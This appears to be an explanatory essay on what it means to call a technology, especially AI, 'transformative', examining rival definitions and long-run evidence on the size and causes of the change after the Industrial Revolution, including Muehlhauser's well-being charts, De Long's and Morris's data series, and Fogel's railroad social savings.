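# Measuring how transformative a technology is, and judging comparisons with the Industrial Revolution

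## What does it mean to call a technology transformative?

A transformative technology is one that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or the industrial revolution did. The agricultural revolution was the shift from foraging to farming, and the Industrial Revolution was the shift to mechanised production that began in Britain in the eighteenth century. The term took on this meaning in a debate about artificial intelligence. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Holden Karnofsky (2016) explained which future AI systems most concerned his employer, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He roughly defined transformative AI as AI that "precipitates a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or ...".

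The comparison is not limited to AI. *Transformative development*, a wiki entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, first described a transformative technology as one with the potential to bring about a transition comparable to the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution. A later version covers any development at least as significant as those revolutions, so potential is no longer enough, and the development need not be a technology. Karnofsky's candidates besides AI include very cheap clean energy and radically better manufacturing, but also pandemics and dramatic shifts in cultural values.

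### Karnofsky's detailed definition

Karnofsky thought his rough definition left a lot of room for judgment, so he wrote a second one. An AI system meets this second definition if it fits at least one of three descriptions.

One description, which concerns science, requires systems that can do everything human scientists do in developing some other technology, without human help. People must eventually credit that technology as the main driver of a transition on the scale of the two revolutions. The systems don't have to work alone in practice. Karnofsky thought scientists and machines might well go faster together, and he wrote "unaided" to distinguish such systems clearly from the AI of 2016.

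By another definition, AI is transformative if it can perform, unaided and for about what it would cost to employ people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or over half of the world's wages. The two thresholds can differ because a surgeon has one job but earns as much as many farm labourers. Karnofsky concedes in a footnote to Open Philanthropy's copy of the post that a machine far more intelligent than any human would fail this test if it were too expensive to run. He considered that a minor discrepancy because computing tends to get cheaper quickly.

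The remaining description covers surveillance, autonomous weapons and other technologies with AI at their centre, if they advance far enough to be the main driver of such a transition. The science clause instead covers cases where AI invents something else that transforms society.

These clauses depend on different kinds of fact. An economist could judge the labour clause met from a demonstration and a price list, before any worker had lost a job. The weapons and surveillance clause requires a transition in society. The science clause requires both an ability in the machine and a judgment by later observers about which technology mattered most. Karnofsky admitted that the detailed definition is "far from precise" and that neither definition strictly implies the other. He expected anything that met the detailed definition to quite likely meet the rough one too, but that is a forecast about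 how economies respond to cheap machine labour. Someone could accept the definition and still doubt the forecast, for instance because laws or customers might keep people in jobs that machines could do.

### Effects or capabilities

Most terms for advanced AI describe what a machine can do. Karnofsky discusses three. A superintelligence, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it, greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Artificial general intelligence could perform any intellectual task that a human can. High-level machine intelligence could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. "Transformative AI" is instead defined by its effects on society. The Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, also explains this in its wiki entry *Transformative AI*.

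Karnofsky's reasons for the comparison come from grantmaking. Open Philanthropy judged a cause partly by how many people it affects and how deeply, and it deliberately looked at extreme cases, even unlikely ones. In US policy, those cases were worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. For AI he wanted a larger scale, so he asked what the most significant developments in history had been and whether progress in AI could compare. He thought most causes could not. The agricultural and industrial revolutions came to mind because he believed both had permanently changed the nature of civilisation.

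A definition based on effects also includes machines that are very good at a few things and poor at the rest. Karnofsky imagined systems that lack many ordinary human abilities but can read the scientific literature, form hypotheses and design experiments, and so speed up technological progress as much as the Industrial Revolution did. He wanted to include such systems because their risks and benefits might differ from those of a superintelligence and still deserve attention. He also wanted to include them because his forecast, a probability of at least 10% that transformative AI would arrive within 20 years, relied on there being many routes to it, some of which would not require copying most of what a human brain does.

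The drawback of defining transformative technology by its effects is that nobody can establish those effects by examining the machine. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) gives the example of the aircraft carrier. The British Navy invented it in 1918 and imagined it as a platform for planes that would spot for battleships. The Japanese and American navies used it as a mobile airfield, and that changed naval warfare. Inspecting the ship in 1918 would have shown what it could do, but its effect depended on how admirals chose to use it.

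### Rival definitions

Horowitz nonetheless defines transformative AI by capability. He uses the term for systems that can do more than one narrow task, such as playing a video game, but are not yet superintelligent. That range is enormous, and he does not say how far beyond a narrow task a system must go. A program that plays video games and sorts photographs arguably qualifies, though nobody would compare it to the invention of farming. Unlike Karnofsky's definition, his also excludes a superintelligence or a narrow surveillance system even if it remade the world.

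Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Oxford, also defines transformative AI by its effects but sets a lower threshold. *AI Governance* (Dafoe 2018) describes it as advanced AI that could lead to "radical changes in welfare, wealth, or power". A radical change in power alone would therefore qualify, even if nobody became richer or healthier. In a footnote, he says he means impacts of intermediate size, above the everyday reorganisation of industries and below the two revolutions, for which he reserves the phrase "revolutionary impacts". He thinks a broader term would connect his research agenda to the wider conversation about AI, most of which does not concern revolutions, but might draw attention away from the largest effects. He leaves "radical" undefined, though his introduction treats a change comparable to "the nuclear revolution" as large enough.

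Baobao Zhang and Dafoe returned to the historical comparison in their report on a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults for Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI. They described transformative AI as advanced systems whose long-term impacts "may be as profound as the industrial revolution". Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, compared this wording with the other three and found all four ambiguous. They argue that naming the Industrial Revolution is more specific than "radical" but still leaves it unclear what a comparable change would look like, and they propose three levels of transformation in place of one. Zhang and Dafoe's version is also vague in two other ways. "Long-term" has no end date, so a technology could never be shown to fall short of the definition, and "may be" makes the definition depend on how probable such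 impacts are without saying how probable they must be.

*What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, a later note by Luke Muehlhauser, reports that most people who encountered Karnofsky's stricter definition misunderstood it, tending to picture too small a change. Muehlhauser thought the mistake understandable and blamed it partly on talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", a phrase Klaus Schwab used as head of the World Economic Forum. The phrase sounds like Karnofsky's definition but usually refers to a much smaller change. In the long-run measures Muehlhauser charted, the change after the first industrial revolution was far larger than the changes after the second and third, and larger than those that came with the Black Death or the two world wars, so numbering the revolutions wrongly suggests that they were roughly equal.

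Economists use a related term, general purpose technology, which can cause similar confusion. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use it for a technology that starts with much room for improvement and eventually becomes widespread, with many uses and many spillover effects, meaning benefits to other sectors and further inventions there. Steam engines, electricity and computers are standard examples, and Horowitz puts AI in the same class. The term describes how widely a technology spreads, not how large a change it causes. Electricity reached nearly everything, yet Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone do not rank its effects with those of the Industrial Revolution. Nuclear weapons have few uses, but they changed how great powers weigh going to war with each other.

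### The two yardsticks

The agricultural revolution began about 10,000 BCE and took thousands of years. People in the Middle East, and independently in China, the Americas and elsewhere, started growing crops and keeping animals. Bands of foragers gave way to villages and eventually to large settled civilisations. Most of this happened before anyone kept written records.

The Industrial Revolution is far better documented. Historians usually date it from about 1760 to 1830, though Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone extend it to the middle of the nineteenth century. Production in Britain shifted to machines in factories, and many of these machines came to run on coal and steam. Other countries followed. Economic historians consider it important mainly because of how incomes changed afterwards.

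Economists measure a country's output with gross domestic product, the value of all the goods and services it produces in a year. Dividing this by the population gives output per person, a rough guide to average living standards. The growth rate is the percentage by which output rises in a year, adjusted for changing prices. According to the Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), an introduction to the work of that year's economics laureates, income in Sweden and Britain rose and fell between the early fourteenth century and the start of the eighteenth, with almost no growth overall. The printing press and Newton's laws of motion both date from those centuries. From the early nineteenth century, growth of almost 2% a year became normal in many industrialised countries, with around 1.5% in Sweden and the United Kingdom.

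Such seemingly low rates produce large gains over time because they compound. At 2% a year income doubles in 35 years, and at 1.5% in about 47. Over two centuries, 1.5% a year multiplies income roughly twenty times and 2% more than fifty times. The period was unusual because growth continued. Earlier societies had short bursts of growth, which economic historians call efflorescences. *Nobel Prize in Economics* (Caprettini, 2025) reports that none lasted more than a few generations before war, epidemics or natural disasters undid the gains.

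The two revolutions are therefore awkward to use together as standards. The agricultural one took millennia and the industrial one, on the usual dating, about seventy years, so a "comparable" transition might be slow or fast. If living standards stagnated in every society until about 1800, as Caprettini writes, then farming produced no lasting rise in output per person, and economists' favourite measure would fail to detect one of the two events that define the test. The Industrial Revolution also has a narrow and a wide definition. The narrow one covers a few decades of mechanisation in one country. The wide one, which Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also adopt, includes the shift to sustained growth that followed. A new technology could match the Industrial Revolution in the narrow sense but fall far short of it in the wide sense.

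### Four questions in one word

People who call a technology transformative may be making a claim about the size of a change, its cause, whether it was good, or whether anyone could have predicted it. One of these claims can be true of a technology while another is false.

The comparison with the revolutions is directly about size. It requires choosing what to measure, and the case of farming already suggests that this choice can determine the result.

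Karnofsky's terms "precipitates" and "the most significant driver" are causal. Measuring how much a technology changed requires a counterfactual, an account of what would have happened without it. Suppose output per person rises from 100 to 150 while a new machine spreads, but would have reached 140 anyway. The machine then accounts for only 10 of the 50-point increase. This seriously complicates comparisons with the Industrial Revolution, because the leading explanations of it do not rest on a single invention. Joel Mokyr, the economic historian who received half of the 2025 prize, credits a growing exchange between scientific understanding and practical know-how, Britain's many skilled artisans and engineers, and institutions such as Parliament that made it harder for established interests to block change. Comparing AI or the railway with the Industrial Revolution therefore means comparing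 one technology with the combined effect of many technologies and other causes. A technology could fall short of that combined effect and still have done more than any single invention that contributed to it.

None of the four definitions requires the change to be good. Karnofsky's list includes pandemics, and Dafoe's radical changes in power include stronger tools of repression. The growth that followed the Industrial Revolution destroyed livelihoods as well as creating them, and the Nobel Prize's introduction lists climate change, pollution and antibiotic resistance among the problems that need well-designed policies. Mokyr argues that such harms sometimes prompt people to look for remedies. Someone could think him too optimistic and still fully agree with him about how large the change was.

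Recognising a transformative technology in advance is a different problem from recognising one in retrospect. Dafoe remarks that the first domesticated plants and the first steam engines would not have looked revolutionary to most people. Even people close to an invention can misjudge it. Dafoe cites Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years, two years before they built their aeroplane. With penicillin, about ten years passed between Alexander Fleming's discovery and a compelling demonstration that persuaded a major funder to take it seriously. Such misjudgements make it hard to apply the word "transformative" to a technology whose effects have yet to arrive, as Karnofsky and Dafoe both do, although they don't make farming, flight or penicillin any less important in retrospect.

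## How large was the change that followed the Industrial Revolution, and how secure is the estimate?

The fullest attempt to measure the change is Muehlhauser's *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, a personal project published in 2017 that grew out of his work for Open Philanthropy. He listed the aspects of human well-being that seemed most basic to him, looked for a measure of each that went back to about 1000 BCE, and charted the results up to 2000. He concluded that no other transition in recorded history came close to it in size.

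### Six measures of well-being

Life expectancy at birth represents physical health. Output per person and the share of people in extreme poverty, defined as living on less than a dollar a day adjusted for the cost of living, represent economic well-being. The remaining three measures concern people's power to live as they want. Energy capture is the total energy a person uses per day as food, fuel and raw materials. War-making capacity stands in for technology in general, since a society that can bomb the far side of the world within hours can also carry people and goods there. The share of people living in a democracy represents political freedom.

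Muehlhauser took output per person from the economist J. Bradford De Long's reconstruction, *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C. – Present* (1998). He took energy capture and war-making capacity from the archaeologist Ian Morris, who explains his methods in *Social Development* (2010). The table lists the source of each measure and what the chart contains for the centuries before 1800.

| Measure | Source | Before 1800 |
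| --- | --- | --- |
| Life expectancy | Max Roser's compilation, with historians' estimates | A slowly rising line between 25 and 30 years |
| Output per person | De Long | Incomes that De Long inferred from population growth |
| Extreme poverty | Roser and Esteban Ortiz-Ospina, from 1820 | A line with a slight slope |
| Energy capture | Morris | Estimates for the leading regions of West and East |
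| War-making capacity | Morris | Scores for the same regions, which Morris assigned by judgement |
| Democracy | Polity IV, a dataset on political regimes, from 1800 | Zero |

None of the six contains worldwide figures recorded at the time. The flat lines may still be roughly right. Every regional estimate of ancient or medieval life expectancy that Muehlhauser found was below 45 years, and many were far lower.

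Muehlhauser also wanted to include subjective well-being, such as happiness and a sense of meaning, and social well-being, such as trust and good relationships. He dropped both because researchers began measuring them only recently, and the missing curves are hard to guess. People who now live in conditions like those of the pre-industrial past report low satisfaction with their lives, which suggests a large improvement. But people also get used to their circumstances, and most people in the past may have done so. He thought the share of people who were not enslaved might be the best measure of political freedom, and he started collecting estimates. Slavery declined in medieval northern Europe while it flourished in the Islamic world, and he gave up without knowing whether the curve would look like the others.

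The differences Muehlhauser did find are very large. Average world life expectancy varied by about 5 years before industrialisation, and by 2000 it was about 36 years above its pre-industrial peak. For comparison, he cites an estimate that a universal cure for cancer would add 2.83 years to life expectancy in the United States, less than a twelfth of that worldwide gain. De Long estimates that world output per person, in 1990 dollars, stayed between about $90 and $200 from ancient times to 1800, then rose to $300 in 1850, $679 in 1900 and $6,539 in 2000.

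These numbers describe what happened after about 1800, whatever the cause. Muehlhauser assumes for convenience that the Industrial Revolution was the main cause, but he calls that view "quite plausibly wrong, and certainly hard to prove". Estimating how much of the growth came from steam or railways requires other methods.

### Why the Black Death does not show

Muehlhauser then asked whether any earlier event had bent the curves in either direction. The obvious candidates for a downward bend were the deadliest catastrophes of recorded history. He considered those that lasted three decades or less, and by his estimates these eight killed the largest shares of the world's population:

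| Catastrophe | Years | Share of world population killed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black Death | 1345–1353 | 9.7% |
| Genghis Khan's conquests | 1206–1227 | 9.5% |
| An Lushan Rebellion | 755–763 | 5.6% |
| Xin Dynasty | 9–24 | 5.3% |
| Fall of the Ming Dynasty | 1635–1662 | 4.6% |
| 1918 flu pandemic | 1918–1919 | 3.3% |
| Second World War | 1939–1945 | 2.9% |
| Plague of Justinian | 541–544 | 2.7% |

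The percentages are rough. For the Black Death, Muehlhauser took the geometric mean, 37.7 million, of the lowest and highest death tolls he found plausible. These were about 21 million and 68 million, or roughly 5% and 18% of the people then alive. The high figure includes 15 million deaths in Asia for which he had no direct evidence.

He found that none of these events, including the Black Death, produced a lasting change in any of the trends. His charts would have missed a brief change, because he drew pre-industrial life expectancy as a smooth slope and his yearly population data interpolate between sparse estimates. His argument therefore depends on the trends having recovered after each event. In the population series that De Long uses, world population fell from 370 million in 1340 to 350 million in 1400, then rose to 425 million by 1500.

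A catastrophe could also have mattered in ways that would not appear on a chart. Some historians argue that the Black Death loosened medieval society, which helped bring about the Renaissance, then the Scientific Revolution and eventually industry. Muehlhauser finds this possible but considers it a very long chain of speculation. A disaster such as the fall of Rome might also have prevented an imminent industrial revolution. He doubts this because industry seems to have needed several conditions at once. Heron of Alexandria described a working steam engine and Archimedes practised something close to modern physics, yet no industrial revolution followed. He is not very confident of this view, and it is hard to see what evidence could settle the matter.

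The First World War and the 1918 flu together killed about 4.1% of the world's population, and growth continued. Muehlhauser would start to worry seriously about a catastrophe undoing the gains if it killed about four times that share, which he rounds to 15%. He admits that the multiple is somewhat arbitrary, but he had little else to go on because there was no example of a reversal.

### Where the output figures come from

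*How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (What We Owe the Future, 2023) identifies only two attempts to estimate long-run world growth that come close to best practice: De Long's series and the Maddison Project, which continues the work of the economist Angus Maddison.

De Long had Maddison's income estimates from 1820 onwards and population estimates for all of history. He noticed that between 1820 and the Second World War, the world's population grew faster when average income was higher. Each extra percentage point of population growth was associated with about $1,165 more income per person. He assumed that the same relation held before 1820 and used it to calculate earlier incomes from population growth.

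The idea behind this comes from Thomas Malthus. In a poor farming society, better harvests allow more children to survive, the larger population divides up the same land, and income falls back towards subsistence, so slow population growth is a sign of poverty. De Long cheerfully says that this lets economists "make data up out of thin air" in Equitable Growth's reprint, *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present* (2014), which includes passages not in the 1998 paper. The flat line before 1800 is therefore mostly slow population growth converted into dollars. If disease held down the population even where people ate well, De Long's method would make them look poorer than they were.

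*Economists vs Historians on Economic History*, a blog post by an ancient historian, argues that much historical evidence contradicts De Long's assumptions. Hanson (2000), who used the series to divide history into growth eras, calls the method clever but points out that the figures before 10,000 BCE depend on speculations that were already forty years old.

Maddison's approach has problems too. Asterisk's *GDP*, a magazine essay on long-run growth statistics, traces the Maddison Project's figures for the Roman Empire to a single paper, which had only one wheat price for Egypt from the mid-first to the mid-second century. The economic historian Gregory Clark said Maddison's figures for before 1820 were no more real than medieval relics. He thought the estimates for the medieval period were too low, because English labourers in the 1440s earned several times what they needed to subsist. If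 Clark is right and the same was true elsewhere, growth after 1800 started from a higher base and the total increase was smaller.

### When did growth speed up?

De Long's second adjustment affects both the size and the date of the change. Maddison's figures value past production at recent prices, without adjusting for the fact that people in 1800 could not buy a refrigerator or an antibiotic at any price. De Long estimated that about three quarters of the world's spending in the 1990s went on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800. In some growth models, real output is purchasing power multiplied by the number of goods available, so he multiplied growth since 1800 by an extra factor of four. He called this choice somewhat arbitrary and also published the series without it. Muehlhauser used the series that includes it.

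The yearly growth rates implied by the two versions are:

| Period | With new goods | Without new goods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1750–1800 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 1800–1850 | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| 1850–1900 | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| 1900–2000 | 2.3% | 1.6% |
| Total increase, 1800–2000 | 34-fold | 8-fold |

Without De Long's adjustment for new goods, the world economy grew no faster per person between 1800 and 1850 than in the half century before, and growth picked up only after 1850. De Long spread his factor of four evenly over the two centuries, which adds about 0.7 percentage points to growth in every year from 1800. The bend at 1800 in Muehlhauser's income chart therefore comes from that decision. New goods surely made people better off, but De Long's calculation doesn't show that they began to do so at a steady rate in 1800.

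The adjustment could also be too small. Asterisk reports calculations by the economist William Nordhaus, who tried to account for improvements in quality. Conventional figures show American real wages rising by 1,363% between 1800 and 1992, while Nordhaus's estimates range from 4,000% to 19,000%. Estimates of how much richer people became can differ more than tenfold, depending on how economists treat things that earlier generations could not buy.

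The choice of vertical axis can also change when growth appears to take off. On a linear axis, growth would probably seem to take off in the twentieth century, because De Long's adjusted figure for 1850 is less than a twentieth of the figure for 2000, the one for 1900 is about a tenth, and the one for 1950 is a quarter. A logarithmic axis gives every doubling the same height, whether from 100 to 200 or from 3,000 to 6,000, so the slope shows the growth rate. On that axis, the line clearly steepens in the nineteenth century.

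A logarithmic axis also makes earlier changes visible. In De Long's figures, income more than doubled between 1300 and 1800, from 89 to 195. On a linear axis, that rise is less than 2% as tall as the one that followed, but on a logarithmic axis it is 22% as tall, or 37% without the adjustment for new goods.

*How Sharp a Turn Did Humans Take in the Industrial Revolution?*, a blog reply to Muehlhauser, uses this point to question how unusual the period was. On a linear chart, anything that grows at a constant percentage rate seems to speed up suddenly, at a date that depends on the scale. But constant growth makes a straight line on a logarithmic axis, and De Long's series isn't straight. Its growth averaged about 0.1% a year from 1500 to 1800 and about 1.8% over the next two centuries, or 1.1% without new goods. The blogger accepts that calculations by other commentators favour a real break,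 but worries that measurement gets worse further back in time and that slow early progress could look like no progress.

That worry casts more doubt on the date of the change than on its overall size. Even if the true figure for 1500 were three times De Long's unadjusted estimate, world income per person would still have risen fourfold by 2000.

### How Morris built his indices

To explain why Western societies came to dominate the world, Morris built an index of social development, which he defines as a group's ability to master its surroundings and get things done. The index has four parts: energy capture, the size of the largest city, war-making capacity and information technology. For each part, the society with the highest value in 2000 gets 250 points, and he scores other times and places in proportion.

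His figures cover only the most developed region, or "core", of the West and of the East at each date. The Western core lay mostly around the eastern Mediterranean until about 1400, then moved through Europe and reached North America by 2000. A chart of Western energy capture therefore compares ancient Egypt or Iraq with the modern United States. Muehlhauser guesses that a worldwide curve would rise less steeply.

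For energy, Morris began with the best records and worked backwards. Americans each used about 230,000 kilocalories per day in 2000, so one point equals 920 kilocalories. Statistics on coal and other fuels go back to the early nineteenth century, but they mostly leave out the wood, straw and dung that peasants burned. Morris added estimates for these and arrived at 92,000 kilocalories in 1900 and 38,000 in 1800. For earlier periods he started from six rough estimates that the geoscientist Earl Cook published in 1971 without giving sources, and adjusted them using wages, house sizes, household goods and similar evidence.

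Morris calls his estimate of 32,000 kilocalories for 1700 a guess, but thinks it is probably within 10% of the truth. He reasons that a figure above 35,000 would leave too little room for the extra energy that industry and transport used during the eighteenth century, and that a figure below 30,000 would make the growth of trade and manufacturing since 1400 hard to explain.

Estimating war-making capacity takes much more judgement. Morris considers the number of fighters, the range and force of their weapons, their speed, their supplies and their morale. He gave the United States 250 points in 2000 and estimated that Western forces had been fifty times weaker in 1900, which makes 5 points. He calls that ratio a "guesstimate" and thinks 100 to 1 just as plausible. For 1800 he divided by ten, to get 0.5 points, though he says the true ratio could easily be 20 to 1. War-making capacity rose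 500-fold in two centuries on his main figures and about 1,900-fold on the alternative ones. Either way, the armies of 1500, with 0.13 points, were barely stronger than those of Rome, with 0.12.

Currie (2014), in *Developing Scales of Development*, admired the project but criticised the scoring. Morris weights the four parts equally, but energy capture generally supplies 75% or more of the total because the other scores are tiny for most of history. In 1800 the West had 41 points for energy and half a point for war. Currie also objected that Morris set some military scores by comparing East and West directly, such as Ming China with the Habsburg and Ottoman empires, which builds part of the answer into the index. Still, Currie found roughly the same long-run pattern in the populations of the largest cities, which he considered the most objective data.

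Those criticisms matter more for Morris's comparison of East and West than for the size of the modern rise. A more serious problem for Muehlhauser is that Morris did not set out to measure well-being, and says that higher social development does not mean that people are luckier or happier. Nuclear weapons, for example, are evidence of great technical ability, but they hardly made anyone's life better. In 1961 the Soviet Union tested a bomb with the force of at least 50 million tons of TNT, over seventy times what the US Eighth Air Force dropped on Germany in three years.

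### Six measures or one?

Muehlhauser was struck that all six lines bend sharply upwards shortly after 1800. He points out that health, wealth and freedom could instead have risen and fallen separately. If the lines are independent, their agreement is strong evidence of a large change.

The measures overlap a good deal, as Muehlhauser acknowledges. Morris, who supplied two of them, describes war-making capacity as "a function of energy capture" and says most such traits were largely redundant through most of history. Factories and power stations raise both energy use and output. Extreme poverty depends on average income and how income is distributed, so it almost has to fall when incomes multiply, unless nearly all the gains go to a few people. So perhaps only production, health and political freedom could easily have moved separately.

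The lines rise together, which is good evidence that the change reached many parts of life. It is weaker evidence of how large the change was, because the early part of nearly every line relies on the assumption that pre-industrial societies stagnated, and if that assumption is wrong, several lines are wrong at once.

The curves also bend at different times. Muehlhauser quotes Roser's finding that world life expectancy has more than doubled since 1900, to nearly 70. It must have been below 35 in 1900, so most of the 36-year gain came in the twentieth century. About 98% of the rise in Western war-making points since 1800 also came after 1900. On a chart that covers three thousand years, a century takes up about 3% of the width, so bends in 1800, 1850 and 1900 look like one.

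Gallardo Albarrán (2022), in *Industrialization, health and human welfare*, describes work with Herman de Jong that combined wages, life expectancy, working hours and inequality in England between 1760 and 1850 into a single measure of welfare. Before 1800, life expectancy rose by five years, but real wages fell and inequality grew. Annual working time rose from about 2,500 to 3,200 hours over the whole period. On this measure, welfare fell by about 0.3% a year until 1800 and then rose by about 0.7% a year. The rise came mainly from higher wages, as life expectancy stagnated. GDP per person shows a slight gain before 1800 and overstates the improvement over the whole period. Gallardo Albarrán concludes that workers' lives did not improve dramatically until after 1850.

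### A slow revolution in Britain

Output also grew slowly in these decades. In the 1980s and early 1990s, the economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley sharply lowered the accepted estimates of British growth during the Industrial Revolution. Older estimates had given too much weight to cotton, which grew very fast, while much of the economy still used traditional methods. In their revised estimates, income per person grew by well under 1% a year up to 1830.

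Later research also suggests that England's economy grew before the Industrial Revolution. Stephen Broadberry and colleagues reconstructed output back to 1270. Their figures broadly agree with Crafts and Harley's for the Industrial Revolution, but show England growing richer in earlier bursts, including after the Black Death and in the late seventeenth century. Paul Bouscasse, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson estimated productivity, which is how much people can produce with given amounts of labour, land and capital. They found no growth before about 1600, slow growth for the next two centuries and faster growth from about 1810. On this evidence, growth began before 1760, the usual starting date for the Industrial Revolution, and its main acceleration came after that date.

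Crafts (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, argues that the essence of the Industrial Revolution was the "invention of a new method of invention", which sped up technological progress in the long run, rather than rapid productivity growth in the short run. On this view, comparisons with the Industrial Revolution should look at a technology's effect on long-run technological progress. Crafts thinks AI might be the basis of another industrial revolution if it makes research and development more productive.

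If Crafts is right, output is a late sign of the change. Even with perfect statistics, an economist in 1830 would have seen modest growth and had little reason to expect incomes to multiply many times over. A technology could therefore match the Industrial Revolution in the narrow sense with only a small increase in growth, but nobody could check whether it matched in the wide sense until generations later.

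### Farming on the same scales

Muehlhauser considers the agricultural revolution the best candidate for a change of comparable size, but he leaves it out because the data are so poor. De Long's and Morris's data series go back that far and allow a rough comparison.

| Increase in | 10,000 BCE to 1 CE | 1800 to 2000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| World population | Over 40-fold | 7-fold |
| World output per person | 1.2-fold | 34-fold, or 8-fold without new goods |
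| Energy capture in the Western core | 6-fold | 6-fold |

Measured by population, the farming revolution was far larger than the Industrial Revolution. It hardly changed output per person, although De Long's method assumes nearly that result. The two revolutions raised energy capture about equally, but the increase took ten thousand years with farming and two hundred with industry. Morris rejects Clark's claim that the average person in 1800 was no better off than one in 100,000 BCE. He argues that food per person barely improved, but houses, tools, clothes and fuel slowly did.

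Population is the most secure of the three, but its early figures still disagree. De Long's source puts it at 5 million people in 5000 BCE, while another estimate he mentions is about eight times higher. Karnofsky's *Did life get better during the pre-industrial era?* uses a dataset in which the population grew from about 4 million in 10,000 BCE to 10 million by 7000 BCE.

Karnofsky thinks the extra people probably lived worse lives. He guesses that most foragers before farming lived in small, mobile bands with little formal hierarchy. Farming kept people in one place, where some could accumulate wealth and rule over others, and slavery seems to have been present in most early farming states. He estimates from his reading that the rate of violent death perhaps doubled. He found no clear offsetting benefit for the average person. Child mortality seems to have stayed about the same, and the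 life expectancy of today's foragers, around 35 years, is close to that of eighteenth-century Sweden.

Some of the evidence conflicts. In the reprint of his paper, De Long says that men before farming averaged 69 inches, as they do today, while men in pre-industrial farming societies averaged about 63 and had worse teeth and less iron in their diet, which would mean a severe decline in nutrition. Karnofsky puts foragers at only 63 to 66 inches, about the same as or slightly below later Europeans, which would mean almost no decline. Estimates from skeletons also put prehistoric life expectancy at around 20 years, much lower than estimates from living foragers. Karnofsky says that if he came to trust the skeleton estimates, he might conclude that health had improved through nearly all of history.

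His case for a decline is therefore stronger on hierarchy and slavery than on health, and he says he could easily change his mind. But the definition has a problem even if farming did not make life worse, because farming's main measurable effect was more people, while industry's main effect was more output per person. A technology that doubled everyone's income and left the population unchanged would look important compared with the Agricultural Revolution but minor compared with the Industrial Revolution.

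## How much of a change can be credited to one technology?

Muehlhauser's charts show how far health, incomes and energy use rose after 1800, but not what raised them. A large change after an invention doesn't prove the invention had a large effect. Something else may have caused the change, or another technology may have been available that could do nearly the same job. The invention may also have mattered only in combination with several others, which makes it unclear how to divide the credit.

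### The stirrup and feudalism

In *Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962), the American historian Lynn White Jr. traced feudalism to the stirrup. By his account, stirrups reached the Franks, who ruled much of what is now France and western Germany, in the early eighth century. A rider braced by stirrups could hold a lance under his arm and strike with the weight of the horse behind it. Horses, armour and training were expensive, so the Frankish ruler Charles Martel seized church lands and gave them to followers who would fight for him on horseback. These grants created a class of landed warriors.

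Peter Sawyer and Rodney Hilton attacked White's book in "Technical Determinism", a 1963 article in the journal *Past & Present*, accusing him of drawing a chain of doubtful deductions from scanty evidence. No Frankish writer recorded the stirrup's arrival. White inferred it partly from new kinds of spear and partly from a change in the verbs writers used for mounting a horse, from leaping to climbing. Even a secure date would not establish how riders fought. The Bayeux Tapestry, made more than three centuries later, still shows many Norman horsemen throwing their lances or stabbing overhand.

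A chain of reasoning like this is less likely to be right than any one of its steps. If four steps are each 80% likely given the ones before, the chance that all four are right is only 41%.

White also knew that other peoples, including the Anglo-Saxons, had stirrups and did not develop feudalism in the same way. He answered that a new device "merely opens a door" and compels nobody to enter. That is sensible, but it greatly weakens his claim. If the stirrup led to feudalism only where a ruler had church land to seize and a reason to seize it, then the ruler and the land also account for part of the change.

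### Fogel's imagined canals

American railroads are far better documented than Frankish cavalry, and canals were an obvious alternative to them. In *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964), the economic historian Robert Fogel challenged the assumption, held by many historians, that nineteenth-century growth depended on the railroad. He pointed out that a technology can spread everywhere and still be worth little. If railroads had been very slightly cheaper than canals and otherwise identical, they would have taken all the traffic while saving shippers almost nothing.

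Fogel measured what he called the social saving, the extra cost of moving the same goods between the same places without railroads. Leunig (2010), in *Social Savings*, gives the general formula:

social saving = (unit cost without the technology − unit cost with it) × quantity used with it

Suppose an innovation lets a million people buy something for $8 instead of $10. The social saving is $2 million, or 2% of national income in a country that earns $100 million.

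The social saving usually overstates the benefit, because people buy less of something when it costs more. If only 800,000 people would have paid $10, they save $1.6 million between them. The other 200,000 valued the product at between $8 and $10, so they gain perhaps $1 each, and the total benefit is $1.8 million. The error is larger when prices fall further. For passenger railways in England and Wales in 1865, Leunig calculates that the social saving would be 4.5 times the actual benefit to travellers, assuming that fares fell to an eighth of the stagecoach price and demand responded strongly. This bias suited Fogel's purpose, because he wanted to show that railroads had not been indispensable, and a low upper limit on their value was enough for that.

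The estimated saving from a technology depends heavily on what people would have used instead. Railroads would have saved more than a third of American national income in 1890 if wagons had been the only alternative. With canals also available, the saving on farm goods shipped between regions was only about 1% of national income.

Shipments within regions were harder to estimate because some farms were far from water. Fogel concluded that farming would have been profitable only within about forty miles of a navigable waterway. According to National Review, 76% of the farmland of 1890 lay within that distance of current or former canals. He then imagined 37 more canals, totaling 5,000 miles, and worked out their routes and gradients from detailed maps. With these canals, better roads and some land left unfarmed, the saving on shipments within regions fell to as little as 0.8% of gross national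 product, a measure similar to GDP.

Fogel roughly extended his results to other freight, but not to passengers, and found that railroads were worth at most 4.7% of gross national product in 1890. An economy growing at 2% a year adds that much in a little over two years.

Railroads helped most where they replaced wagons. Albert Fishlow, who studied American railroads at about the same time, attributed only 8% of the total saving to the trunk lines, which were the busiest but mostly followed routes that already had good canals.

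### Why later estimates came out larger

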